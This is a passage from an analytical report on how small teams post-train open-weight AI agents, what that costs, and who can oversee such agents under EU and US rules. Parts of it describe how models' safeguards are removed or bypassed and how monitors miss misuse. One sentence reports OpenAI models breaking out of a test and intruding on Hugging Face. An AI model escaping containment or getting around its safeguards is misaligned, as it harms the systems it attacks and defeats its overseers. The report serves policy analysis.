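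However, a failure with today's methods does not prove that the weights have reached their limit. Reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing about a task if every attempt fails, so fine-tuning on good examples might still teach it to solve the chemistry problems. *PostTrainBench* shows more clearly that weights can be trained to perform better than an agent manages: the best agent averaged 5% on AIME problems, while the developers' own versions of the same models averaged 29.2%.

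A model's size and pre-training still limit how much it can improve after release. A small model can store only a limited amount of information, and post-training on a small team's budget cannot replace trillions of tokens of pre-training. The models with the most room to improve are therefore likely to be large and well pre-trained, and these are also the most expensive to run and retrain.

For now, small teams usually don't need to improve old weights because newer ones are available. By the time s1 appeared, DeepSeek had already released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that was much cheaper to run than Llama 3.1 405B. Latent ability would matter more if developers stopped releasing strong weights, because small teams would have good reason to keep improving the last ones they had.

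## Have small teams matched frontier agents?

Small teams have matched leading closed models on some familiar coding tests and beaten strong ones on narrow professional tasks. On newer, harder tests of agent work, the best-known small-team model scores about half as high as the leaders. Most of its score on the familiar tests came from the model it was built on.

### SWE-2 on familiar tests

Cognition, the American start-up that sells the coding agent Devin, describes its researchers as "a small team", though they have far more money than most small teams. On September 10, 2026, it released SWE-2, a coding model it had trained from Kimi K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the model scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, a test of software work. Kimi K3 scored 44.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 50.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53.3%.

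Kimi K3 therefore scored 88% as high as SWE-2 before Cognition trained it. Moonshot had already put K3 through extensive reinforcement learning for coding, so Cognition started with a good agent. Cognition's training added 5.8 points, closing 87% of the gap between K3 and Fable 5.1. SWE-2 also cost 64% less to run on this test than Fable 5.1.

The lower cost comes partly from the reward that Cognition used in training:

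R = S − λₑC,

where S is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the attempt's cost, and λₑ is a penalty for effort level e. Users choose the effort level, which controls how much work the model puts into a task. Of two successful attempts at the same level, the cheaper one earns more. Cognition set each penalty according to how much K3's score rose with extra spending at that level, and trained all the levels in one run. It also tripled the number of practice tasks and used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find and fix weak checks.

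Cognition built FrontierCode itself, which is a reason for caution. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its scores from Cognition's own leaderboard and notes that different models ran in different scaffolds. The main set has 100 tasks, so SWE-2's 0.9-point deficit to Fable 5.1 amounts to less than one task. But SWE-2 also did well on tests that Cognition didn't write. It scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ahead of Fable 5.1's 91.4%. It scored 73.0% on DeepSWE 1.1, close to GPT-6 Astra's 74.1%, and the unmodified K3 had already beaten Fable 5.1 on that test.

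### The gap on harder tests

The same model looks much weaker on two harder tests.

| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Closed model | Share of the gap that training closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | Claude Fable 5.1: 50.9% | 87% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | Claude Fable 5.1: 55.8% | 17% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | Claude Opus 5.5: 45.5% | 22% |

The two harder tests measure different things. Terminal-Bench 4 has difficult problems, but its instructions state exactly what the agent must do. In one task, the agent must write a faster version of part of a Python library for analysing networks. The new version must give the same results as the original and run a particular calculation at least 5,000 times faster.

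Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) leaves more unstated in its prompts. A prompt might describe a bug in one part of a program when a related part has the same bug, and a good agent should find and fix both. More than 20 experienced open-source developers built the tasks from programs they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Solutions that fail an essential requirement score zero. The model solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1.

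SWE-2 scored about half as high as the leading closed model on both tests, so its weakness is not confined to vague instructions. Cognition's training still seems to have taught the model more than what familiar tests reward. SWE-2 beat K3 by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1, 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4 and 6.2 on FrontierCode 2.0. As a share of K3's score, the improvement was larger on the harder tests (27% and 35%, compared with 13%).

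The training therefore transferred, but K3 started much further behind on the harder tests, and a six-point gain was not enough to catch up. Much of this gap did not show on FrontierCode 1.1 because strong models score so similarly on it. Eight models that Cognition compared on both versions scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 and between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new version.

Several closed models also dropped sharply. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, and Meta's Muse Wonder fell from 47.0% to 24.3%, almost the same as SWE-2's score. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stayed above 40%. So SWE-2 had caught up with some large companies' models but not with the frontier.

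### When does post-training add most?

Cognition has released three models in 2026 that show how the gain depends on the starting model. The first, SWE-1.7, came out in July. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) describe training it from Kimi K2.7 Code, using computers on three continents. Reinforcement learning can be spread out this way because the machines that produce attempts need only occasional copies of the updated weights. The team also taught the model to summarise its progress and continue from the summary, so it could work on tasks too long for its context window.

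The third model, SWE-2 Flash, followed in November. Cognition built it from Inkling-Small, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines that is about a tenth of K3's size. These are the three models' scores on FrontierCode 1.1:

| Model | Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 Flash | Inkling-Small | 21.5% | 45.5% | 24.0 |
| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 Code | 30.1% | 42.3% | 12.2 |
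| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |

The weakest starting model gained the most. Post-training seems to add more when the original developer has left much of the agent training undone than when it has already done that training well, as Moonshot has. Pan and colleagues argue that their result challenges the idea of a "post-training ceiling", since Kimi K2.7 had also had extensive reinforcement learning. More training did still help, but the gain halved with the next, stronger Kimi model, even though Cognition had many more practice tasks by then.

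SWE-2 Flash's gain is hard to compare fairly with others because Cognition added a training stage it had not used before. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that the company first trained Inkling-Small on "a few trillion tokens" of code, scientific articles and other text. This stage, called mid-training, resembles pre-training but uses more carefully chosen data. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence.

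Most small teams can't afford mid-training on that scale. Inkling-Small uses only 12 billion of its 276 billion parameters for any one token. Training usually takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so if "a few trillion" means three trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 150,000 hours, which would cost around $300,000 at $2 an hour. The actual cost was probably higher, since training a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token rarely reaches 40% of peak speed.

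The score rose from 0.9% to 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4 and from 3.2% to 24.0% on FrontierCode 2.0. The FrontierCode score matches SWE-2's, even though the model is much smaller than SWE-2. Cognition attributes most of the improvement in its reinforcement learning to better and more varied tasks, so the newer training recipe might also improve a larger model more than SWE-2's recipe did.

Choosing a better starting model can still achieve more than training a worse one. In Cognition's own comparison, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two much smaller open-weight models that Cognition had not modified, beat SWE-2 on Terminal-Bench 4 with scores of 41.8% and 42.3%. But they did worse than SWE-2 on FrontierCode 2.0, scoring 14.2% and 19.3%.

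A small team's lead can also disappear quickly. Moonshot published K3's weights 19 days after Cognition released SWE-1.7, which 17 named authors had produced. On the full set of 150 FrontierCode 1.1 tasks, the unmodified K3 scored 58.2% and SWE-1.7 scored 54.6%, according to Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*.

Cognition trained SWE-2 Flash on cybersecurity work to help defenders, which raised the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, from 11.3% to 34.8%. Attackers could use the same abilities, so the company is not publishing the weights for now and plans to share them only with trusted industry partners and research laboratories. This limits the spread of one model, but anyone can download GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored 36.0% on the same test.

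### Narrow professional work

Small teams have come closest to the frontier, and sometimes passed strong closed models, when they have trained for one kind of work. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes one such project in consulting, banking and corporate law. Mercor sells training data written by experts and worked with the team behind SkyRL, an open training framework. Mercor's test, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks, each set in a simulated company with dozens of documents, spreadsheets and slides, as well as chat and email.

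The team trained Qwen3.5-397B on 1,928 practice tasks that experts wrote in the same three fields and format as the test. The practice tasks and the test shared no simulated companies or prompts. The model's success rate on a single try rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. A much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, overtook Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025.

Part of the smaller model's improvement came before any training. Its slide-editing tool returned no output even when it worked, and its PDF reader scrambled tables. Fixing problems like these raised its average reward from 22.7% to 28.7%, about as much as one pass of training would have added without them. The training algorithm mattered less than the data. The best single adjustment added 3.9 points, while post-training as a whole added 10 to 12.

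The gains carried over to a different scaffold, OpenCode, and both models also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Training for office work therefore made them somewhat better agents in general. But the larger model still failed almost three-quarters of the test tasks on a single try, so it is far from a dependable replacement for a consultant or lawyer.

A start-up called Noeri made a stronger claim in November. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes an automated process that starts with an open-weight model and adapts the data, the scaffold and the weights to one kind of task. These are the best scores it reports on eight specialised tests:

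| Test | Field | Noeri | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB | Law | 40.5% | 18.5% | 7.7% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Business operations | 50.4% | 35.8% | 22.0% |
| AutomationBench | Office automation | 67.8% | 56.0% | 48.9% |
| PRBench | Finance and law | 66.0% | 55.4% | 40.2% |
| HealthBench Professional | Healthcare | 66.1% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| MLCR | Medical records | 79.9% | 79.9% | 73.5% |
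| DrugDiscoveryBench | Drug discovery | 75.7% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| LabBench2 | Biology research | 80.0% | 70.3% | 81.4% |

Noeri says its agents outperform both closed models. The table supports this on five of the eight tests. On the other three, one of the closed models is level or slightly ahead. The most striking result is on the legal test, where Noeri's agent scored more than twice as high as Opus 5.5 and cost $0.92 a task, compared with $6.40 for Opus 5.5.

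The starting model matters here too. On PRBench, an unmodified DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.7%, 6.7 points below Opus 5.5. Noeri's process added 17.3 points, putting it more than 10 points ahead of Opus. Cognition achieved a much smaller gain with K3, probably in part because its goal was broader.

The comparison favours Noeri in two ways. Noeri tailored its own agents to each test but used the closed models largely unmodified, although a tailored scaffold can help a closed model too. It also left out the strongest closed models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. So the results show that a customer with one well-defined job may do better with a specialised open-weight model than with a popular closed one. They leave open how well the same agent would perform on a different job.

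### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 stores most of its 2.8 trillion parameters in four bits (half a byte) each, so the weights should take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, because some parts use more than four bits and the compression needs extra numbers. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives the minimum as one server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, where the model "can barely fit", or 16 of the earlier B200s.

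Older chips can also run Kimi K3. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), by the cloud company Hyperstack, describes running the model on 32 H100s for $64 an hour. Twenty H100s would have enough memory for the weights alone, but the software has to divide the model evenly among the chips, and the next size that works is 32. Running them all month would cost about $47,000 at that hourly rate, which is a discount for spare capacity that Hyperstack can take back at any time.

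Private hosting is very expensive for one person. On Moonshot AI's download page, a user reported that K3 running on 16 H200s produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and a combined 147 a second for 54 simultaneous requests. Even at $2 per chip-hour, Hyperstack's price for the older H100, running one request at a time would cost about $530 per million output tokens. With 54 simultaneous requests, the cost would fall to about $60. Moonshot charged $15 for the same model through its own service.

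Hosting companies can charge so little because they keep newer chips busy with many customers. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* measured costs of $0.08 to $0.26 per million tokens on five types of chip during coding-agent work. Many of those tokens are presumably input, which is cheaper to process than output.

For a lone developer, renting by the token is the obvious choice. Together AI, a hosting company, lists the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 for input it has recently processed and $10 for output. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls with an average prompt of 100,000 tokens, 95% of which repeats earlier text, and writes 200,000 tokens in total. The session would cost

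(1 × $2) + (19 × $0.20) + (0.2 × $10) = $7.80.

### What it costs to train a competitor

A team can rent training in a similar way. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, charges by the token and manages the chips itself. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-397B on 50 million tokens costs $330, according to Huynh (2026) in *Tinker Model Pricing*. Huynh works for a competing cloud company but quotes Tinker's listed prices. Tinker offers only LoRA, so it cannot train all of a model's weights or do mid-training. Larger companies rent training too. Cursor trained Composer 2 on Fireworks' platform, according to the Moonshot statement that Willison recorded.

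Reinforcement learning costs much more than fine-tuning because the model has to produce many attempts at each task. Mercor used 16 attempts per task, each between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens long. If the average was 50,000, one pass through its 1,928 tasks would involve about 1.5 billion tokens. At Tinker's prices for the same model, training on those tokens would cost about $10,000. Generating the attempts would add about $4,000 if the model wrote a third of the text. Long contexts cost two to four times as much, so the total would be roughly $30,000 to $60,000.

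Training all of K3's weights requires far more hardware. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs about 45 terabytes of memory, or 318 H200s. A team also needs chips to produce the attempts. The two largest experiments in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) used one to three chips to produce attempts for every chip that updated the weights. A comparable set-up for K3 would need about 640 to 1,270 chips in total, costing $0.9 million to $1.8 million a month at $2 per chip-hour. Lower-precision arithmetic and moving some data to ordinary memory could reduce these numbers.

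Poorly chosen tasks can waste much of that money. Chen and colleagues trained GLM-5 on 256 H200s, which would cost over $12,000 a day at the same rate. On average, all of the model's attempts succeeded on 55% of the problems, so it learned nothing from those problems. The chips that updated the weights were idle 74% of the time.

Good tasks are expensive when experts have to write them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a large laboratory spends $2,400 on computing power over the life of each task, assuming it uses the task in five training runs. The company therefore argues that paying only $100 for a task makes little sense. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the GLM-5 experiment supports the basic point. If an expert charges $100 an hour, a task as elaborate as those in FrontierCode 2.0 costs over $4,000. Teams that work on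 software can save money by using public code or having a model write the tasks, as the Tmax team did.

Staff can cost more than chips. Cognition released SWE-1.7, which has 17 authors, three months after SWE-1.6. If each author cost $500,000 a year and worked on it full time for those three months, their time cost about $2.1 million.

The table combines these figures into rough budgets for one project. The budgets exclude failed runs, which can easily double the cost of training, and they are not estimates of what any named company spent.

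| | Lone developer | Academic group | Funded start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a K3-sized model | About $8 for a long session through a host | About $2,600 for 40 hours on 32 rented H100s | About $47,000 a month on 32 rented H100s |
| Training | $330 for a small LoRA run on a 397-billion-parameter model | $6,000 to $10,000 for a small model, $30,000 to $60,000 for a LoRA run like Mercor's | $0.9 million to $1.8 million for a month of full training on K3 |
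| Tasks | Public or model-written | Mostly public or model-written | Up to $8 million for 2,000 expert tasks |
| Staff | Own time | Existing salaries | About $2.1 million for three months |
| Likely total | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars | $3 million to $12 million |

Some well-known cost figures are easy to misread. In July 2025, a lone developer built *Terminal-Bench-RL*, a system for training command-line agents on up to 32 H100s. The developer described it as about "$1M worth of compute" and decided that full training was too expensive. At Hyperstack's price, $1 million would rent those chips for 21 months, so the figure probably refers to buying them, and a single training run would have cost far less.

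### How close each kind of team can get

Small teams can already match or beat strong closed models on narrow tasks. An academic group could afford a project on Mercor's scale if it had access to good tasks, and a lone developer could attempt a smaller version. Teams mainly need many realistic practice tasks with reliable checks, which are easier to get in software than in law or medicine.

On familiar coding benchmarks, a well-funded start-up can come within a point or two of the leading closed models if it starts from one of the best open-weight models. An academic group or lone developer can get most of that performance by using the same open-weight model unmodified. K3 alone scored 44.2% on FrontierCode 1.1. SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher, a gain that probably cost millions of dollars.

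None of these teams has matched the frontier in general agentic work. SWE-2 scored less than half as much as Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4, even though its team had a start-up's budget and started from a model that its original developer had already trained extensively as an agent. So far, better open-weight releases have narrowed that gap more than outside post-training has, and a lone developer can use them as soon as a hosting company offers them.

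## Who oversees an agent built on downloaded weights?

When a small team runs an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody outside the team can see the agent's requests, block them or withdraw the model. A hosting company running the same model can do all of this, but only for its own customers. Renting Kimi K3 by the token costs far less than running it privately, so most small teams that use the largest models still depend on a company that could watch them. The main European and American rules on advanced models add little oversight, because they apply only to people who do far more training than most small teams can afford.

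### Three ways to run a model

Every request to a closed model passes through a service that its developer controls. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that this lets the developer check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules, and correct or withdraw the model. The table shows who can do each job under three arrangements, but not how well they do it.

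| Job | Closed service | Open-weight model on a host's servers | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Developer, and any outside testers it invites | Developer tests the original weights; the host can test the version it serves | Developer tests the original weights; only the user can test later changes |
| Log use | Developer | Host | User |
| Block requests | Developer | Host, if it installs filters | User, who can also remove any filter |
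| Close accounts | Developer | Host, though the customer can go to another host | Nobody, since there is no account |
| Issue corrections | Developer, for all users at once | Developer publishes a new version; the host decides whether to switch | Developer publishes a new version; the user decides whether to switch |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Host can stop serving it; other hosts can continue | Nobody but the user |
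| Report incidents | Developer, from its own logs | Host, from its own logs | User, or whoever suffers the harm |

Casper and colleagues use OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o to show how much the ability to withdraw a model matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It couldn't have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can remove the file from a download site, but anyone who already has it can pass it on. NTIA, a US government agency, notes in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

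Under all three arrangements, the original developer can test its weights before release, but the results may not hold for a modified model. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards the developer tested. A team that retrains a model and gives it a new scaffold has built an agent that no one outside the team has tested.

A host's control is also weaker than it looks in the table. Seven companies offered Kimi K3 soon after its release, so a customer banned by one host can try another. A company that sells access by the token processes the text of every request, but one that rents out bare chips, as Hyperstack does, knows who is paying and how long the chips run and doesn't normally monitor what the customer's model is doing.

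### Model-sharing sites

Most people get open-weight models from a sharing site, which can reject a model or remove it later. The largest such site, Hugging Face, hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to the research group AI Forensics.

In November, the AI news site Transformer reported that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had labels such as "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). That is only about one model in 450, but the number has risen quickly. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives more than 6,000 for just one of these labels in May, compared with about 600 in 2024. These counts show how many files are available, but they don't measure how capable the models are or how many people use them for harm.

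Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It may not cover a model that simply lacks safeguards. In early October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had explicitly marketed it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that other models by the same uploader, and similarly marketed models by other people, were still available. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed only one. Its policy already covers models advertised for attacks, so the gap in these cases is in enforcement.

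It is harder to decide what to do about models that merely answer everything. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine". Some of the demand is legitimate. A start-up now sells access to such models, and heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) notes that they help security teams but also create new risks of misuse. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. His point is sound if, as Chan and colleagues argued, more people attempt an attack when it takes less effort.

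A model removed from one site can reappear on another. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of such models, the site removed only some of them. These models are image generators, not agents, but anyone can copy an agent's weights in the same way.

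Hugging Face also hosts demonstrations that let visitors run a model in their browser, and whoever sets one up can see what visitors ask for. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes how researchers set up their own demonstrations and found that 73% of the requests they monitored were sexual, and that most of those were attempts to undress or sexualise a person. The researchers could not have seen the requests of people who downloaded a model and ran it at home.

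### Clouds, training services and accounts

Cloud companies have the most influence over the largest models. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands such as takedown requests have more effect. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of NVIDIA's newest chips, so few people can run it without renting hardware from a company that has their name or at least their payment details. Smaller models can run without rented hardware. The 9-billion-parameter agents from the Tmax project, for example, could run on a good home computer, especially after quantisation.

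Training services such as Tinker see more than a cloud company does, because they receive the training examples and hold the weights during training. They could refuse a customer whose data looks like an attempt to remove safeguards or teach an attack. Such screening is imperfect. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers used commercial fine-tuning services to make models behave harmfully. Once a customer downloads the trained weights, the service can no longer monitor or restrict their use.

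To do much in the world, an agent also needs email, websites, code repositories, cloud accounts and ways to pay, none of which come with the weights. The companies that provide these services can log what the agent does, limit how fast it acts and close its account, wherever the model is running. The payment processors' pressure on Civitai shows how effective such companies can be when they choose to act.

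The target of an attack has records too. In July 2026, Hugging Face used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct an intrusion by OpenAI models that had broken out of a test (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). It could have done the same if the attacking model had been running on someone's own hardware. But each service sees only its own part of an agent's activity, and usually can't tell which model is behind an account. A closed model's developer can see the whole trajectory, including the steps that come before any harm.

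Scaffold makers could collect this information, but they may have good reasons not to. For example, OpenClaw's daily version check protects users' privacy but leaves its foundation with almost nothing to monitor.

### What the EU asks of someone who modifies a model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, who is usually the company that developed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies the model becomes a provider as well. The basic standard is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses computing power:

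C_mod > C₀ / 3,

where C₀ is the number of operations used to train the original model and C_mod is the number used to modify it.

A modifier who crosses this line must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. A modifier who doesn't cross the line has none of these duties.

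If the modifier can't find out or estimate C₀, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of one third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model, or one third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing power. The European Commission expects a modification that meets the threshold to change a model so much that the original provider could not have foreseen the new risks. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a benefit because it lets most developers build on existing models without "excessive regulatory burden".

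Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The one-third test in numbers

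Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ operations. A modifier becomes a provider only by using more than

10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Fine-tuning all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is about 17,000 times too little. To reach the line, the team would have to train on more than 17 trillion tokens.

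The Commission also lets modifiers estimate their computing power from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed in use. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that, it performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The 40 GPU-days of SERA's $2,000 recipe therefore come to at most 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Crossing the line would take about 98,000 GPU-days, or roughly $5 million at SERA's implied price of $50 a day.

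Even a well-funded start-up could stay below the limit. Training all of K3's weights for a month on 1,270 chips, the top of the range estimated earlier, would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well under the limit if Moonshot used at least 10²⁵ operations to train K3.

Mid-training is the most likely exception. Further training normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the test mostly compares the number of new training tokens with the number of original ones. If Cognition trained Inkling-Small on three trillion tokens, it exceeded the threshold only if Thinking Machines had originally used fewer than nine trillion. If Cognition could neither learn nor estimate the amount of original training, a fixed threshold would apply instead. This stage used an estimated 2.2 × 10²³ operations, about seven times the fixed threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model.

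Computing power is a poor guide to how much a small team has changed a model. A better scaffold can add many points to an agent's score without any training. The guidelines exclude the computing power used to train a teacher model for distillation, so a developer can report only a small training run even when the student model has gained a lot from a frontier model. For systemic-risk models, the guidelines count the computing power used to generate private training data, including attempts that the team later discards. This covers much of the computing power used in reinforcement learning, but given the totals above, most projects would still be far below the threshold.

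Regulators like to track computing power because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argued that smaller models, cheap improvements after training and open weights would weaken the link between computing power and danger, leaving developers below a computing-power threshold to decide for themselves whether a model was safe to release.

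The Commission could argue that someone who removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model is a provider, even if they use very little computing power, because the change may significantly affect the model's systemic risk. Under its guidelines, the one-third compute threshold is only an indicator, and each case should be assessed individually. However, the Commission's FAQ describes the threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

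### Other EU duties that can reach a small team

The original developer remains the provider of the original model. Someone who uploads a model to a sharing site counts as its provider, but the site does not. An open licence removes some paperwork for ordinary models but none of the duties for systemic-risk ones. A licence qualifies for this exemption only if it has no conditions triggered by the number of users and never requires a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail this test because it requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement.

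A small team can also become a provider without training anything. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the European market in its terms, then under the guidelines, whoever builds the model into a product for that market counts as the model's provider. A start-up could then have the same duties as a large laboratory while knowing much less about how the model was trained.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that keeping a model private does not always exempt it from the Act either. The guidelines cover a model used only internally if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A hobbyist's personal agent would usually meet neither condition.

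Some rules apply to AI products whatever their training cost. Under guidelines that the Commission adopted in July 2026, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A separate ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent covers anyone who sells such a system or uses one for that purpose. These rules fit small teams better than the one-third test because they depend on what the product does. Enforcing them still requires someone to notice the violation and find the person responsible.

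### American rules reach mainly large companies

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that have used or intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but only a developer's own computing counts toward it. At the price used above, reaching the threshold would cost a small team nearly $150 million. Covered developers must publish information about a new model's uses and limits, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The strictest duties, such as publishing a full safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

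New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows California's approach after amendments agreed with the legislature. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model would fall far short of qualifying under either law.

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2026, a White House meeting between officials and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia produced a framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes it as an attempt to end confusion about regulation. Another voluntary accord followed on September 29. These commitments can improve how the largest American companies test their own models, including any they release openly, but they place no duty on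 someone who downloads and modifies a model.

### Does ordinary law fill the gap?

Breaking into a computer or defrauding someone is a crime whichever tool the offender uses, so a person who does either with an agent can be prosecuted even without special rules for people who modify models. Uren reports that in July 2026 a British court sentenced two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider to five and a half years each for breaching Transport for London's network in 2024. The case was not about AI, but the same offences would apply to someone who used an agent.

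The case also shows the limits of relying on punishment. The sentences came about two years after the breach, and the US Justice Department links the group to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. Criminal law works best against people who intend harm, have something to lose and can be found. It works less well when an agent causes damage that its operator didn't want or expect.

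Investigators also have less evidence when the model runs privately. They can ask the company behind a closed service for its logs, but if a suspect ran the model at home, the only full record of what the agent did may be on the suspect's own disk, where it is easy to delete.

Civil liability could apply to careless operators as well as malicious ones, but a victim must first work out whom to sue. One company may have trained the model, another team retrained it, a volunteer compressed it and a user connected it to a bank account. Casper and colleagues warn that chains like this make it hard to decide who is accountable. Standard licences such as MIT also disclaim the original developer's liability, and a small team may be unable to pay for serious damage.

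The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, closes part of this gap. It covers products sold after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. It can hold someone who substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer, regardless of computing power. But its exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity would cover many of the modified models that volunteers share.

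### Closed services miss misuse too

Oversight of closed services fails too. NTIA notes that users can get around a closed model's safeguards with carefully worded requests or through the developer's fine-tuning service. If the US security agencies' allegations about distillation are correct, American services either did not notice the copying or failed to stop it for nearly two years.

Closed services also block legitimate requests. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July intrusion with leading closed models, their safeguards rejected the request because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company. Without open-weight models, this defence would have been harder.

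Still, an imperfect monitor can be useful against someone who misuses a service repeatedly. If it flags each harmful request with probability m, independently of the others, then the chance that n requests all escape is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

With m = 5% and n = 50, this is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%. Real attackers do better because they learn which requests get through, and they can open new accounts. But a developer that catches an attacker can search old logs for similar behaviour and improve its filters for every user. When the same person runs a downloaded model at home, m is zero because the developer can't see the requests.

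## Can safeguards be built into the weights?

Developers can make some dangerous knowledge hard to restore by keeping it out of a model's training data. This has worked best for specialised facts in fields such as biology, and much less well for hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. No published safeguard reliably stops someone with enough data, expertise and computing power from retraining a model.

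### Refusing and not knowing

Most developers train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned about their subject matter, so a model that refuses may still contain the answer. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove trained refusals.

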